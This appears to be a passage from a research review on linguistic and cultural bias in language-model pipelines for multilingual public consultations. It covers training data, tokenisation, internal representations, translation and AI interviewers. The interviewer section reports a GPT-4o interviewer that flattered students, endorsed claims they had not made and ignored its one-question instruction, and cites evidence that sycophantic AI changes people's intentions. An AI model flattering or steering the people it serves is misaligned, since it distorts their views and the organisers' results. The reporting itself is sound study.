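A model's default answers also don't show everything it has learned about other countries. When Wedgwood and colleagues asked how someone from a named country would answer, GPT-5.4's average distance from that country's respondents fell to 0.27, from 0.34 for its ordinary English answers. Gemini and Qwen also came closest with this wording. The improvement was greatest on subjects such as religion and weak on trust in institutions. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared models' internal representations of 43 countries with survey results. Countries that a model represented as similar also tended to have similar values, with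 correlations between 0.28 and 0.54. Models therefore have some of the information needed to interpret a statement from an unfamiliar culture. But they might not use it when sorting thousands of short statements, or they might misuse it by reading a national stereotype into the words of someone who doesn't fit it.

Two smaller experiments by Atari and colleagues are closer to what a pipeline does. In one, GPT chose which two of three things, such as shampoo, hair and beard, belong together. Hair and beard belong to the same category, while shampoo is used on hair. People in WEIRD societies tend to pair things by category, and GPT's choices were most like those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. Grouping value statements involves a similar choice. A model that groups by category might put "Sit with the elders before you decide" with other statements about making decisions,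 when the participant would have put it with statements about caring for elders, because both concern the relationship with elders.

In the other experiment, GPT listed ways an average person might describe themselves. As people in WEIRD societies tend to do, it gave mostly personal characteristics rather than family ties and social roles. A model that assumes such a person wrote the sentence about the elders may classify the sentence as being about personal choice rather than family responsibility. The experiments date from 2023 and involved no real consultation, so they cannot show how often current models make such mistakes. They are still a reason to test pipelines on short statements about family and obligation, where the model has to infer what kind of person is speaking.

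## How English shapes the processing of other languages

English can influence how a model handles a Hindi or Yoruba statement at several points. It dominates the text most models learned from, affects how software splits a sentence before the model processes it, and leaves traces in the model's internal calculations and in the later training that turns it into an assistant. Researchers have good evidence for most of these influences. But none of the experiments below showed that one of them caused a model to misread a value statement, so that link is an inference, stronger in some cases than in others.

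### Training data

Developers rarely publish how much of their training text is in each language, so outsiders have to estimate it. According to *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 states only that most of the training text was in English, as was most of the data for later alignment training. Kazemi and colleagues used each language's share of the world's websites as a stand-in, since much training text comes from the web. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) instead analysed the languages in text that models generated.

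| Language | Share of websites (percent) | Native speakers (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 49.7 | 380 |
| Spanish | 5.9 | 500 |
| Japanese | 4.5 | 120 |
| Indonesian | 1.2 | 43 |
| Hindi | 0.04 | 350 |
| Amharic | 0.0006 | 35 |
| Hausa | 0.0001 | 54 |

English and Hindi have similar numbers of native speakers, but English has more than 1,000 times as many websites.

Kazemi and colleagues then tested whether a model represents a society's values better when its language is more common online. They used 21 country-language pairs and 94 questions from the World Values Survey. They asked GPT-4o each question in the local language and told it to answer as a citizen of that country. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the human average by at least half of that average. The number of websites in a language, measured on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 44 percent of the variation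 in error rates between pairs for GPT-4o and 72 percent for the older GPT-4-turbo. GPT-4o's error rate was more than five times higher for the languages with the fewest websites than for those with the most.

The scoring rule may exaggerate this link. On a ten-point scale, a model that answers 3 has made an error if people in a country average 2, but it can answer 5 without error if they average 8. Countries where most people firmly reject divorce, for example, would have low averages on whether it can be justified, so small misses there would count as errors. Ethical values were one of only three topics on which the low-resource languages did clearly worse. Richer countries also have more websites, and Qi and colleagues found that income predicts how well a model matches a population.

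A model can perform well in a language that makes up little of its training data, because it can carry over what it learns from other languages. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on five languages in different proportions. Even when 90 percent of the text was English, the models predicted Arabic text competitively.

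There is therefore reasonably good evidence of a link between scarce text and poor imitation of survey answers, although the size of the link is uncertain. It seems likely that scarce text also makes a model misread what individuals write in languages with almost no text, where the model may not know the words. The survey results alone aren't enough to tell whether this also happens in a language such as Indonesian.

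### Tokenisation

Before a language model processes a sentence, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Strings that were common in the text used to build the tokeniser get their own tokens, and the tokeniser splits rarer strings into smaller pieces. Many tokenisers can split text into pieces as small as single bytes, the units in which computers store text.

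The participant who wrote "Sit with the elders before you decide" might have written it in Hindi as "फैसला करने से पहले बुजुर्गों के साथ बैठो". The standard encoding uses one byte for an English letter but three for each Hindi letter or vowel sign, which sets these limits:

| | Words | Bytes | Tokens if the tokeniser knows every word | Tokens if it knows only single bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7 | 37 | 7 | 37 |
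| Hindi | 8 | 106 | 8 | 106 |

Real tokenisers fall between these extremes, usually much closer to the left-hand figure for English. Tokenisers have also improved. Kazemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI example in which the tokeniser introduced with GPT-4o reduced a Hindi text from 90 tokens to 31. The saving for English was only about a tenth because English was already tokenised efficiently.

Companies usually charge by the token, and more tokens take longer to process. Peppin and colleagues show that ChatGPT needed many more tokens for the same content in scripts with fewer digital resources. Extra tokens could also affect whose statements are included in a summary. Suppose a summariser accepts 90,000 tokens at a time, and a typical statement takes 30 tokens in English and 90 in another language. A batch would hold 3,000 statements in English or 1,000 in the other language. An organiser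 who fills each batch to the limit and discards the rest would lose far more statements in the other language.

The effect on meaning is less certain. Harrasse and colleagues found that Arabic words often arrived in small fragments, even though they had built their tokeniser from equal amounts of all five languages. The model's first layers had to reassemble the words before processing them further, and became better at this with more training on a language. This is direct evidence that fragmentation takes up part of a model's capacity, but their models had at most 178 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), far fewer than models in a typical pipeline. Larger models have more layers to spare. The gap in error rates between low-resource and high-resource languages was about ten percentage points narrower for GPT-4o than for GPT-4-turbo. GPT-4o's new tokeniser may have helped,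 but the training data had probably changed too, and the gap narrowed partly because GPT-4o did worse on high-resource languages.

### What the middle layers show

A model passes each token through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer updates a long list of numbers that represents the text so far, and after the last layer the model converts the list into a probability for every possible next token. With a method called the logit lens, researchers can apply this final conversion to the numbers from a middle layer and see which token the model would produce if it stopped there.

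In 2024, Wendler and colleagues used the logit lens, which decodes a model's intermediate layers into words, on Llama 2, a model trained mostly on English. When the model worked in other languages, English words often appeared in the middle layers before the right word appeared near the end. They preferred the interpretation that the middle layers hold concepts that belong to no language but lie closer to English words than to others. A stronger interpretation is that the model translates into English, solves the problem and translates back.

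*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) concludes that they do. Four models wrote whole sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. As Llama 3.1 continued a French sentence about a boat, the English words "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared before the model produced the French nouns, while small grammatical words such as "du" did not pass through English. Across the Mandarin sentences, the share of words that passed through English ranged from 41 percent in Aya 23, trained on 23 languages, to 71 percent in Gemma 2, the least multilingual of the four.

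Schut and colleagues also tried to change what the models wrote. They took the difference between a model's internal numbers for two ideas, such as "love" and "hate", and added it to the model's calculations to push a sentence toward one of them. This generally worked best when they computed the difference from English text, even if the model was reading and writing another language. If the middle layers treated all languages alike, the language of that text should have mattered little.

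Anthropic reached a more mixed conclusion in 2025, when its researchers traced which internal components of Claude 3.5 Haiku contributed to an answer. They asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Mostly the same components represented the ideas of an opposite and of size in all three, while separate components represented the language. When the researchers replaced the "opposite" components with "synonym" components taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the language of each prompt. They had to make the inserted components several times stronger than normal, which suggests they had found only part of the mechanism. English still had an advantage, because the shared components were linked more directly to English words than to French or Chinese ones.

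Some of the disagreement comes from differences in method. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applied several methods to the same internal numbers from up to 12 models. The plain logit lens found much more English than a method that compares the numbers with those the model produces for ordinary text in each language. A model's numbers can therefore resemble its usual numbers for Turkish and still convert most easily into an English word. The comparison can't show which method is right, because nobody knows the true internal language, if there is one, but it does show that a percentage from the logit lens alone is weak evidence that a model works in English. All the methods found differences between models, and in the controlled tests English competed less strongly in the more multilingual ones.

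Two other experiments are more informative about causes because they changed something and observed the result. Harrasse and colleagues trained a model on French, German, Arabic and Chinese, but no English. Its middle layers still formed a space that the languages shared, so English isn't needed to create one. But in the models trained with English, the components for other languages overlapped more with the English ones as the share of English rose.

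Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, copied a model's internal state, one layer at a time, from a translation it had done well into a translation of the same content it had done badly. In a 34-layer Gemma model, a state copied at layer 16 could switch the output to English, even if it came from an unrelated sentence. Copying began to carry over the content at layer 17, and the output settled on a specific language other than English only around layer 24. They repeated the test with reading questions the model had answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. Accuracy rose from 22 percent to 71 percent between layers 16 and 17 when the copied state came from the same question, but stayed near 25 percent, the level of guessing, when it came from a different one. The same order appeared in two other models.

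Most of these findings fit a model that represents much of its content in a shared form and uses English as the default language for expressing it. This matters for a consultation if the shared form loses some of the participant's meaning. The tests don't settle whether it does, because they relied mostly on words and facts with easy equivalents, such as water, animals, opposites of "small" and capital cities. A duty toward elders that has no exact English name is a harder case. The model might represent it accurately, or it might substitute the nearest concept it learned from English text. Harrasse and colleagues report one encouraging example, in which a model linked the Arabic word for "heart" to its older sense of change, a connection it couldn't have taken from the English word. Until someone runs such tests on moral terms that translate badly, the internal evidence gives reason to suspect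 recasting but can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

### Training after pretraining

A model first learns to predict text, a stage called pretraining. It then usually goes through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns from examples of requests and good answers. Preference tuning often follows, rewarding the kinds of answers that raters prefer. Peppin and colleagues report that the datasets used for instruction fine-tuning are almost entirely English.

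Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, looked for the stage at which cultural preferences appear. They wrote 1,320 questions about culture that named no place, such as what values shape family life, and translated them into 24 languages. They told eight models to choose a place and answer briefly. Depending on the model, 43 to 78 percent of answers concerned a country where the question's language is official. Among the remaining answers, Japan was the most common choice for five models and the United States for two, while Gemini 2.5 Flash chose them equally often. A preference for the West alone can't explain a skew that puts Japan first.

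The researchers then compared models before and after the later training, this time only in English. They scored how evenly the answers were spread across countries, from 0 for a single country to 1 for a perfectly even spread. The score fell in seven of eight models. In OLMo, a family of open models released with their intermediate versions, most of the change came during supervised fine-tuning. One OLMo model fell from 0.84 to 0.63 at that stage and ended at 0.64 after the remaining training. Another later regained about half of the drop.

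This is good evidence that later training can narrow the range of examples a model gives, at least in English. The comparison is not quite clean, because models fresh from pretraining only continue text, so the researchers had to give them sentences to complete instead of questions. The range of countries also widened in most models, even as answers concentrated on a few of them. Bayazit and colleagues found that instruction tuning did little to make models' internal states more similar to those for English. Later training seems to have more effect on which cultural content a model tends to produce than on which language its middle layers resemble.

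A test in *The Culture Funnel* (2026) suggests that the language of the tuning data also affects a model's knowledge. On questions about everyday life in 16 countries and regions, asked in English, a model tuned on English examples scored 0.311 out of 1. The same pretrained model scored 0.359 after tuning on what appears to be a multilingual version of those examples. The gains did not go mainly to neglected places. Scores rose from 0.494 to 0.590 for the United States and from 0.161 to 0.212 for Nigeria, but fell from 0.305 to 0.269 for Assam.

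Choosing Japan as an example is very different from misreading a statement by someone in Kenya. The most similar risk in a pipeline arises when a model has to supply something itself, such as an illustration for a category or the missing background to a vague answer, because it may then draw on the few countries it tends to choose.

### Cultural knowledge that models leave unused

A model can answer a cultural question incorrectly even when it has the relevant knowledge. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025), Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered orange. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered green.

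They measured this gap in seven models with multiple-choice questions, such as which of two names, one American and one local, is more common. In one condition, the question was in Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali and named no country. In the other, it was in English, with a sentence saying which country the user lived in. Models usually scored more than 10 percentage points higher in the second condition, and the gap was 68 points for one small model in Bengali. Larger models had smaller gaps, with 35 points for a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and 22 for one with 27 billion.

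The two conditions differ in language as well as in whether they name the country, so part of the gap could arise because a model reads Bengali less well than English. But adding a single local word, such as the name of a dish, a currency or a city, before the local-language question made the gap much smaller. A model that couldn't understand the question would have gained little from that word, so poor comprehension is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

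This is compatible with the results of Fernandez de Landa and colleagues, whose models usually linked a language to its own countries, because those models had been told to pick a place. Veselovsky and colleagues left the place unmentioned, as most users do, and the models often did not take it into account. The language of a question also affects how well a model answers it. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found that accuracy on questions about a given country's culture varied significantly from one language to another.

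Of the mechanisms in this section, unused knowledge is perhaps the one that could most clearly lead a model to misread a value statement. "Sit with the elders before you decide" mentions no dish, currency or city that would indicate where the participant lives, but the original language is at least a weak clue. Translating the statement first removes that clue, leaving the model with none unless the organisers pass on the participant's country. None of these experiments compared how a model sorts real statements with and without the country, though that would be a simple test.

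Naming the country has its own drawback. When Veselovsky and colleagues did so in requests for short stories, the stories became more alike in all five models they compared, and more stereotyped. If a model is given a statement's country of origin, it might likewise interpret the statement through a stereotype.

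## Asking the questions: translated prompts, AI interviewers and writing aids

The problems discussed so far arise when a model processes a statement that a participant has already made. Organisers also use models earlier, to translate questions, conduct interviews and help people write. At that stage a model can change what a participant says, and careful translation or sorting afterwards cannot recover the answer they would otherwise have given.

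### Translating the question

Abstract words cause much of the trouble in translating questions. English speakers use "fair" for equal shares, rewards that match effort, and following the rules. Another language may need a different word for each, so a translator who picks one narrows the question to one of these meanings.

Survey researchers commonly deal with this in three ways. In forward translation, someone who knows both languages writes a version in the new language. In back-translation, a second translator who hasn't seen the original translates that version back, and the researchers compare the result with the original. In panel review, several speakers of the new language discuss the wording.

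Suppose the organisers of the career consultation want to ask, "How much should an AI system respect a young person's autonomy when it gives career advice?" A Hindi translator has several candidates for "autonomy":

| Hindi | What it suggests in ordinary use | Likely back-translation |
|---|---|---|
| *svayattata* | Formal; the self-government of a university or region | "autonomy" |
| *svatantrata* | Freedom, including a nation's independence | "freedom" or "independence" |
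| *apni marzi* | One's own wish, sometimes with a hint of wilfulness | "own wishes" |

The first candidate comes back as a perfect match, so organisers who compare only the English texts would choose it. But a participant who knows the word mainly from news about universities may find the question puzzling. Back-translation is good at exposing omissions, reversed meanings and plain mistakes, but not words that are too formal or too loaded, because a competent second translator can still work out which English word the first one meant. It can also count against a phrase that participants would understand more easily.

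A panel of Hindi speakers would probably notice the formality. They might also object to the English question, which assumes that the decision belongs to the young person. The organisers could then drop the abstract noun and ask, "Who should have a say in a young person's choice of career?" One translator writes *rai suni jaye*, and another writes *rai mani jaye*. This time back-translation is useful, because the first comes back as "whose opinion should be listened to" and the second as "whose opinion should be followed". The English phrase "have a say" leaves open how much the opinion counts, so the organisers have to decide what they meant and rewrite the English too.

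Panels also miss some errors, because their members are often educated bilinguals who read the English concept into the translated word without noticing. Organisers can catch some of these errors by asking a few ordinary participants to explain in their own words what the question means.

A language model can produce a forward translation and a back-translation in seconds, but its back-translation is a weak check on its own forward translation. If the model has learned to pair *svayattata* with "autonomy", it will probably do so in both directions.

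Wording can also mislead people who share a language. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment in which Indians and Americans all wrote in English. One task was about favourite holidays, but the equivalent term in India was "festivals", so the researchers, several of whom had lived in both countries, put both words in the question. Back-translation could not have flagged this difference because the question did not need translating.

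### How follow-up questions steer an answer

An adaptive interviewer improvises its follow-ups, choosing which part of an answer to pursue, how hard to press and when to move on. Suppose a participant says that a young person should listen to the family but also think about what they enjoy. The interviewer could reasonably ask either what the family might know that the young person doesn't, or what the young person enjoys. The first question will fill the transcript with remarks about family, and the second with remarks about personal preference. A model that later sorts the transcript will therefore have mostly one kind of remark to work with.

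The organisers' expectations can also reach the participant this way. Anthropic (2025) first tested its interviewer on 1,250 professionals, and included hypotheses about each group in the model's standing instructions. These hypotheses may have helped the model plan relevant questions, but they could also have led it to look for what the researchers expected.

In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a voice version of GPT-4o interview 15 students in the United States about using AI, then classified all 428 of its turns. The model asked students to expand on something they had said in only 4.9 percent of its turns. Of the turns that contained a question, 28.7 percent contained more than one, although the model had instructions to ask one at a time. Students often answered only the first part.

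The model also tended to agree with the students. When one suggested that companies might train new staff with AI simulations, the model encouraged the student by praising the examples, but also added that AI could "definitely speed up learning processes", which the student had not claimed. When the student then described some drawbacks, the model said the student was right about those too. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between affirming a person's effort and endorsing their position, and found that the model did both, often in the same turn. Fifteen students and one model version are too few to show how common this is elsewhere.

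A model's agreement can change what people say next. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people discussed a real dispute from their own lives with a model that either agreed or disagreed with them. The agreeable model weakened people's intentions to act for the benefit of others. They were seeking a view on a dispute rather than answering a consultation, but an opinion on how to treat the other party is very close to a value statement.

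Careful instructions seem to help. Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, told their AI interviewer to stay neutral on migration policy and not to steer people toward a preferred answer. On average, the 571 Germans in the final sample rated it as impartial. But the instructions did not carry over to GPT-5. When the team tried that model shortly before fieldwork, it lost focus and asked far too many probing questions, so they stayed with GPT-4o. An organiser who switched models halfway through a consultation could end up pressing later participants much harder than earlier ones.

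### When the interviewer's manner depends on the language

Participants can judge whether an interviewer seems impartial, but not how it treats people who speak other languages. The best evidence that Claude's manner varies comes from Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026). The researchers sampled 309,815 conversations in which users had given Claude a subjective task, divided equally among three Claude models and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai. Claude marked which of 339 values its replies expressed in each conversation, and the researchers condensed these into four scales, including one from warmth to rigor. They controlled for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed, so the results should not simply reflect what speakers of different languages ask about.

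Claude leaned most toward warmth in Hindi and Arabic, where it used polite language and humour and affirmed people's ideas and work. It leaned most toward rigor in English and Russian, where it challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of how good it is.

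The size of the difference is less certain than its existence. The four scales together capture only 15 percent of the variation in the values Claude expressed. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* notes that Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models studied, also did the labelling. Anthropic checked the labels by hand and tested the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but could not rule out remaining language bias. If Sonnet 4.6 labelled ordinary Hindi courtesy as warmth, the measured difference would be larger than the real one.

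An interviewer that behaved this way would weaken comparisons between languages. Suppose that 60 of every 100 participants in each language first say they want AI to make them more productive, and that half of those 60 would mention time with their family if asked why. The interviewer asks 80 percent of the 60 in English, but in Hindi it praises the first answer more often and asks only 40 percent. As a result, 24 English speakers and 12 Hindi speakers mention family, and the published result shows a 12-point difference even though both groups want time with family equally often.

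The error could also be in the opposite direction, because a warm manner might put people at ease and lead more of them to mention family without being pressed. Identical behaviour in every language would not fully solve the problem. A request for evidence that sounds normal in Russian might sound rude in Hindi, and people who feel rebuffed may say less.

Anthropic's data came from ordinary conversations, and instructions to an interviewer might reduce or remove the differences. No published study seems to have measured whether an AI interviewer affirms or challenges people more in some languages than in others. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) let participants choose their language, but it expressly did not try to validate the interviews across languages. *Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI*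 (2026) varied the interviewer's manner, but only in Hindi. Its voice survey had a neutral version that offered no encouragement, a gentler one that reassured hesitant people, and a third that added small acknowledgements such as "Ji" and "Hmm". Repeating that design in several languages would help separate the effect of manner from the effect of language.

Organisers who already hold transcripts could start more cheaply by counting probes, challenges and endorsements in each language, much as Zhang and colleagues did for English. Native speakers would do the counting.

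### Suggestions while people write

Some participants get help with the answer itself, for example from software that suggests the next few words. Agarwal and colleagues tested how such suggestions affect writing. They recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had lived in one country all their lives. Each participant wrote four short texts in English, three about a favourite food, a celebrity, and a festival or holiday, and one asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned 65 of them to receive suggestions from GPT-4o, which appeared in grey as they typed and could be accepted by pressing a key.

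The researchers turned each text into an embedding and compared every Indian text with every American text on the same topic. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average pair written with suggestions was more similar than about 67 percent of the pairs written without them.

To find out which group's writing had moved toward the other's, the researchers compared texts each group wrote with suggestions to texts the other group wrote without them. Suggestions brought Indian writing closer to unaided American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and American writing closer to unaided Indian writing by 0.12. Both effects are small, and the statistical tests make them look more certain than they are. Only 53 people wrote without suggestions, but the tests counted each of their 2,784 cross-country pairs of texts as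 separate evidence.

The suggestions also made Indian and American texts harder to tell apart. A simple classifier distinguished them with 90.6 percent accuracy when people wrote unaided and 83.5 percent when they had suggestions. For the leave requests alone, which contain few obvious cultural references, accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 percent. Corrected grammar does not explain the convergence, since suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups.

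The suggestions changed the details of what people wrote more than their choice of subject. GPT-4o's first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas, but about the same share of Indians wrote about Christmas with suggestions (5 of 36) as without them (3 of 24). Those who wrote about Diwali without help often described worship and the festival's religious meaning. Those who had suggestions wrote more about sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

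None of the four tasks asked people directly what they value, and newer models may make better suggestions. But this kind of change can remove the point of a short value statement. Someone who wants to recommend consulting elders might type "Sit with" and accept the suggestion "a mentor before you decide", and the submitted sentence would no longer mention elders. A test of processing fidelity that starts from the submitted text would not detect the change.

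### What an organiser can choose

When a consultation uses only a few languages, organisers can write the questions in all of them together and change the English whenever another language exposes a problem. This takes longer than translating a finished English text, and it needs capable people in every language. A consultation in 70 languages may be able to do this only for its main questions. Publishing every version at least lets outside speakers find faults in the wording.

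Adaptive follow-up questions can uncover reasons that nobody planned to ask about. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, describes the quality of such questions as unclear, although two of the studies it cites suggest that they produce deeper answers. Fixed follow-ups miss some of these reasons but make answers easier to compare, because everyone gets the same questions. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) used four fixed follow-ups, identical for everyone, as a control for its adaptive ones. A consultation that wants to compare countries could ask a fixed question and a fixed follow-up first, calculate its percentages from those answers alone, and then have the interviewer ask adaptive questions to collect explanations and quotations.

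Whoever uses an adaptive interviewer should keep the same model throughout, though the supplier may make this impossible. DeepSeek withdrew the model used to interview the first group in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* before the second group began. Instructions also need enforcing, since the students' interviewer often failed to follow a simple one. Zhang and colleagues propose checking each question before the participant hears it, which would add some delay.

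Organisers can test an AI interviewer on simulated participants first. In *InterviewPlayground* (2026), repetitive questioning was the most common failure in both simulated and human interviews, so these tests can reveal faults that also occur with people. Interviewing the same simulated person in every language would be an easy first check for differences between languages. It can't replace trials with people, because the model playing the participant may also behave differently across languages.

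Writing suggestions help people who find writing hard, and Indian participants finished about 35 percent faster with them. For a consultation about values, though, it seems better to leave them out of the answer box and let people write in their own language or speak. In Wuttke and colleagues' interviews, people who spoke produced about twice as many words as people who typed, but dropouts were concentrated among those who had to use voice, and most people who had a choice preferred to type. It is therefore sensible to offer both, provided the organisers record which one each person used. Otherwise, if Hindi speakers mostly talk and German speakers mostly type, a difference between speech and writing could be mistaken for a difference between cultures.

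## Translating the answers into English: what is lost and what survives

Organisers must decide whether to translate participants' answers into English before sorting them. Translating first gives staff and software a single language to work in, so one reader can apply the codebook to every statement, but any translation errors carry through to every later step. Working in the original languages avoids those errors, but a model may read some languages worse than others, or coders in different countries may interpret the codebook differently. Staff who read only English will struggle to notice either problem.

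### Translating first, or sorting in the original

*Everything You Need to Know About CS Education* (Dzialets, Potriasaeva et al., 2025) reports a survey of 18,032 people in 173 countries who were learning to program. They could take the survey in any of ten languages. GPT-4o translated every answer to the eight open questions into English before proposing topics. Two of the researchers then checked the answers under each topic and added new topics, partly because GPT-4o had put many unrelated answers under "Other". The paper describes no check of the translations. Participants had not agreed to share their own words, so the public dataset contains only the categories, and outsiders can't look for mistranslations. The risk is probably modest for a question about coping with frustration, where the categories include taking breaks and setting goals, but it would be greater for a question about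 what people owe their parents.

Pew Research Center's *The pros and cons of using professional translators vs. Google Translate* compares the two on answers much closer to value statements. People in 17 societies gave nearly 19,000 answers, in 12 languages, about where they find meaning in life. Pew paid professional translators to sort the non-English answers in the original language, using a codebook with 20 categories. This cost about a quarter as much as having them translate everything. The translators also supplied full English translations for a random tenth of the answers. Pew's own staff sorted these translations to create a standard for comparison, and later sorted Google Translate versions of the same answers.

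Pew measured agreement with the standard using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for full agreement and 0 for chance level. The translators who sorted the original answers scored 0.70, and the staff who read Google's English translations scored 0.67. The gap was much wider for Greek (0.76 against 0.58) and Korean (0.83 against 0.66), but those figures are based on only about 100 answers per language. One Greek participant said that nothing satisfied them in the current situation, which Google translated as "No supply matter matter data of the statements we are".

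The near-tie overall probably overstates how well Google Translate did. Pew's staff sorted both the Google versions and the standard, whereas the translators were different people who might have understood the codebook differently. The standard was also in English, so the comparison could not detect anything lost in both professional and machine translation.

Scholz, Dorer and Zuell (2021) got more encouraging results with English and Spanish answers about the meaning of "left" and "right" in politics. Their data were good both when they sorted translated answers and when bilingual coders sorted the originals. They traced some of the remaining errors to very short answers, which are also common in consultations.

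### What English can leave out

Politeness and rank are easy to lose because English has few grammatical ways to mark them. In *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025) describe a Japanese employee who is asked whether a report will be ready by five o'clock. The employee may reply "It is possible" to signal hesitation, and an American may take this as a yes. A coder who read only the English might likewise count a participant's hesitant answer to a proposal about AI as support.

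Tenzer and colleagues tested translation in the other direction. They gave GPT-4.5 five emails from American employees to their supervisors and had it translate each into Japanese with three different prompts. The first only asked for a translation, the second described the reader as a Japanese supervisor, and the third also explained Japanese business etiquette. Fifty native speakers rated the emails' politeness, directness and formality. The average ratings for the three prompts were 5.52, 5.72 and 5.83 out of 7, so even the plain translations did fairly well, and most of the improvement came from describing the reader.

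The raters did not see the English originals, so they judged whether an email sounded appropriate, not whether it was accurate. In an email asking for more time, the third prompt led GPT-4.5 to add "my failure to check properly", although the American writer had blamed an outdated dashboard. That addition might help an employee get an extension, but a translation used in a consultation should not include an apology the participant never made. When translating into English, a model told to write naturally could just as plausibly make the opposite mistake and remove a participant's hesitation or deference.

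A literal translation of an ironic answer can reverse its meaning. A German who is asked about AI career advisers might write "Das hat uns gerade noch gefehlt", literally "That was just what we were missing", which usually means "That's the last thing we need". A current model would probably recognise such a common phrase, but models still mistranslate other figurative language. In *Evaluating LLMs on Chinese Idiom Translation*, Yang, Dou and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4, the best of nine systems, made errors in 28 percent of cases. In *Be My Cheese?* (2026), native speakers of 15 languages judged seven newer models' translations of marketing emails, and even the strongest models did not consistently keep figurative meaning.

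Translation can also weaken or strengthen what someone says. "I suspect" and "I am convinced" might both become "I think". In *Contextual effects of sentiment deployment in human and machine translation*, Comstock, Sharma and Belov (2025) found that machine translation narrowed a text's range of meanings, especially for words about knowledge and belief, while human translation did not. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) used small language models to translate text into another European language and back, then tested whether a classifier could still detect the emotions in it. In the worst cases, the classifier's score fell by 21.8 percentage points for desire and 15.7 for anger, though the best combination of model and prompt did much better.

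Translation can also make a word look like praise when the original is not, as with some German adjectives in *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026). The lead annotator labelled English translations of chatbot replies, and native speakers then corrected the labels using the originals. "Vivid" and "practical" looked like praise in English, but both German annotators would have rejected that label for *bildhafte* and *praxisnah*. Annotators changed labels only sometimes, but any mistakes they left uncorrected would affect a count of positive statements.

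English also has only one word for "we". Many languages distinguish a "we" that includes the listener from one that does not, as *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (2025) notes. "We should decide how AI is used here" could translate a Tamil sentence that begins with *naam*, which includes the person addressed, or one that begins with *naangal*, which leaves them out. The first could be a call to decide together with the organisers, and the second a demand that the community decide without them.

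Some words have no close equivalent in English. The Hindi word *lihaz* can mean regard for other people together with the restraint one shows in front of them, such as not contradicting an elder in public. "Respect" loses much of the restraint, and "consideration" loses the difference in rank. A translator has to choose between such words, and may recast the idea in terms of another moral tradition.

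A translation can be good overall and still get individual terms wrong. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), specialists judged three commercial models' English translations of the ancient Greek physician Galen. The models usually kept the general sense and the argument, but sometimes mistranslated key terms. The researchers suggest that a model could keep an uncertain term in its original form and put its best guess in brackets. A translated consultation answer would then read "Show *lihaz* (respect, restraint) toward elders." This would be especially useful for short value statements, whose meaning may depend entirely on one such word.

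### Moral content in 50,000 translated posts

These examples show what can go wrong, but not how often moral meaning survives. *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (Skórski, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that it often does. The study used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to translate 51,744 Reddit and Twitter posts from English into Polish for about $200. Trained annotators had already labelled the English posts using Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Many posts had no moral label.

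Skórski first turned each post and its translation into embeddings, using a model that places sentences from different languages in the same space. The average cosine similarity between a post and its translation was 0.89, compared with about 0.30 for random pairs. Skórski then tested whether posts that were close together in English were also close together in Polish. The score was 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical arrangement.

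Skórski next tested whether software could still detect the moral content. He trained separate sets of simple classifiers on the English and Polish embeddings and compared their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen post with a label higher than a randomly chosen post without it. A value of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. For the care label on Reddit posts, the AUROC was 0.850 in English and 0.843 in Polish, so the Polish classifier would rank about seven fewer pairs correctly out of every 1,000.

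Most gaps were similarly small:

| Foundation | Gap on Reddit | Gap on Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| Care | 0.007 | 0.010 |
| Fairness | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| Loyalty | 0.010 | 0.014 |
| Sanctity | 0.001 | 0.011 |

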